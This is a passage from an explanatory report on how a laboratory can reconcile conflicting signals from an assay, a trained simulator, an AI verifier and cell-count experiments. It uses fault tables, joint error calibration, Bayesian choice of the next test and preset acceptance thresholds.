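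In other cases, the experiment can't distinguish between the rival explanations, as with the A-Lab's X-ray patterns for compounds in which two metals scatter X-rays almost equally. Or nobody may have tested the conditions in question, such as the high temperatures in Li and Xiong's work on mirrors. A reliable measurement at a low temperature does not carry more weight than a well-tested simulator when the claim is about high temperatures.

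When an experimental result conflicts with a theory that many independent observations support, as Weber's gravitational-wave detections did, there is good reason to look for faults in the experiment before revising the theory. A simulator deserves the same trust only if it rests on equally well-tested theory, so a neural network trained on a few hundred similar assays does not deserve it.

### A procedure for reaching a decision

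The laboratory should start by listing the faults that could mislead its checks, and marking which checks each fault would affect. For the claim that compound X slows cell growth, the list might look like this:

| Possible fault | Luciferase assay | Simulator trained on luciferase data | Verifier that reads the assay report | Cell count with a new batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compound X inhibits luciferase | Affected | Possibly affected | Affected | Not affected |
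| The first batch contains an impurity | Affected | Not affected | Affected | Not affected |
| The stock of cells is unusual | Affected | Not affected | Affected | Affected |

The verifier shares the assay's weaknesses because it works only from the assay's report. Its approval should count as a check on the reasoning and arithmetic, not as a second measurement. The table also shows that even the cell count needs a different stock of cells if the claim is meant to apply more widely.

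Next, staff should calibrate the checks on claims known to be true or false, without telling the AI system which are which. They should count joint errors as well as each check's separate errors. Suppose the simulator and verifier each pass 20 per cent of false claims. Out of 100 known false claims, both should pass about 4 if their errors are independent, and about 20 if they always pass the same ones. A test of 100 claims is large enough to show that difference. The laboratory can then use the measured rate of joint passes instead of multiplying the two separate rates.

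The laboratory should then choose the test that best distinguishes between the remaining explanations. King describes how Adam, the robot scientist that came before Eve, stored rival hypotheses about yeast genes in logical form, chose experiments to tell them apart, and revised their probabilities after each result.

Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that compound X slows growth, a 40 per cent chance that it only inhibits luciferase, and a 20 per cent chance that an impurity in the first batch slows growth. Each test has an 85 per cent chance of a positive result if there is something to detect, and a 5 per cent chance if there isn't.

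| Next test | Probability that compound X slows growth, after a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Luciferase assay, same batch | 40% | 40% |
| Cell count, same batch | 64% | 13% |
| Cell count, new batch without the impurity | 92% | 10% |

Repeating the luciferase assay would not change the laboratory's decision. The cell count with a new batch of the compound is the best choice unless it costs much more than the other options. If the count is negative, the laboratory still won't know whether luciferase inhibition or an impurity caused the original result, but it may be able to drop the compound without knowing.

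Before seeing the results, the laboratory should decide how sure it has to be to accept or reject a claim. If accepting a false claim does nine times as much harm as accepting a true one does good, the laboratory should accept only claims with a probability above 90 per cent. It should reject claims below a second, lower threshold and leave the rest undecided. It should report how many it leaves undecided, as Oikonomou and Raonic did for their four-summary rule.

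Conflicting signals will often leave a claim between the two thresholds. In the example with a 5 per cent starting probability, suppose the claim passes the verifier and the experiment but fails in the simulator. The verifier is clearly not copying the simulator here. If the errors are independent, the claim now has about a 33 per cent probability of being true, which is much higher than before but still too low to accept. Under a majority vote, the laboratory would accept a claim that is probably false. It should instead withhold a verdict and find out why the simulator rejected the claim.

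It should also withhold a verdict if the decision depends on an assumption about shared errors that it can't check. When all three signals pass, the probability that the claim is true is 95 per cent if they are independent and 80 per cent if the verifier copies the simulator, so with a 90 per cent threshold the verdict depends on which assumption is right. A positive result from another experiment with the same error rates and no faults in common with the first would raise the probability to more than 98 per cent in either case. A negative result would lower it to between 39 and 74 per cent, and the claim would remain undecided.
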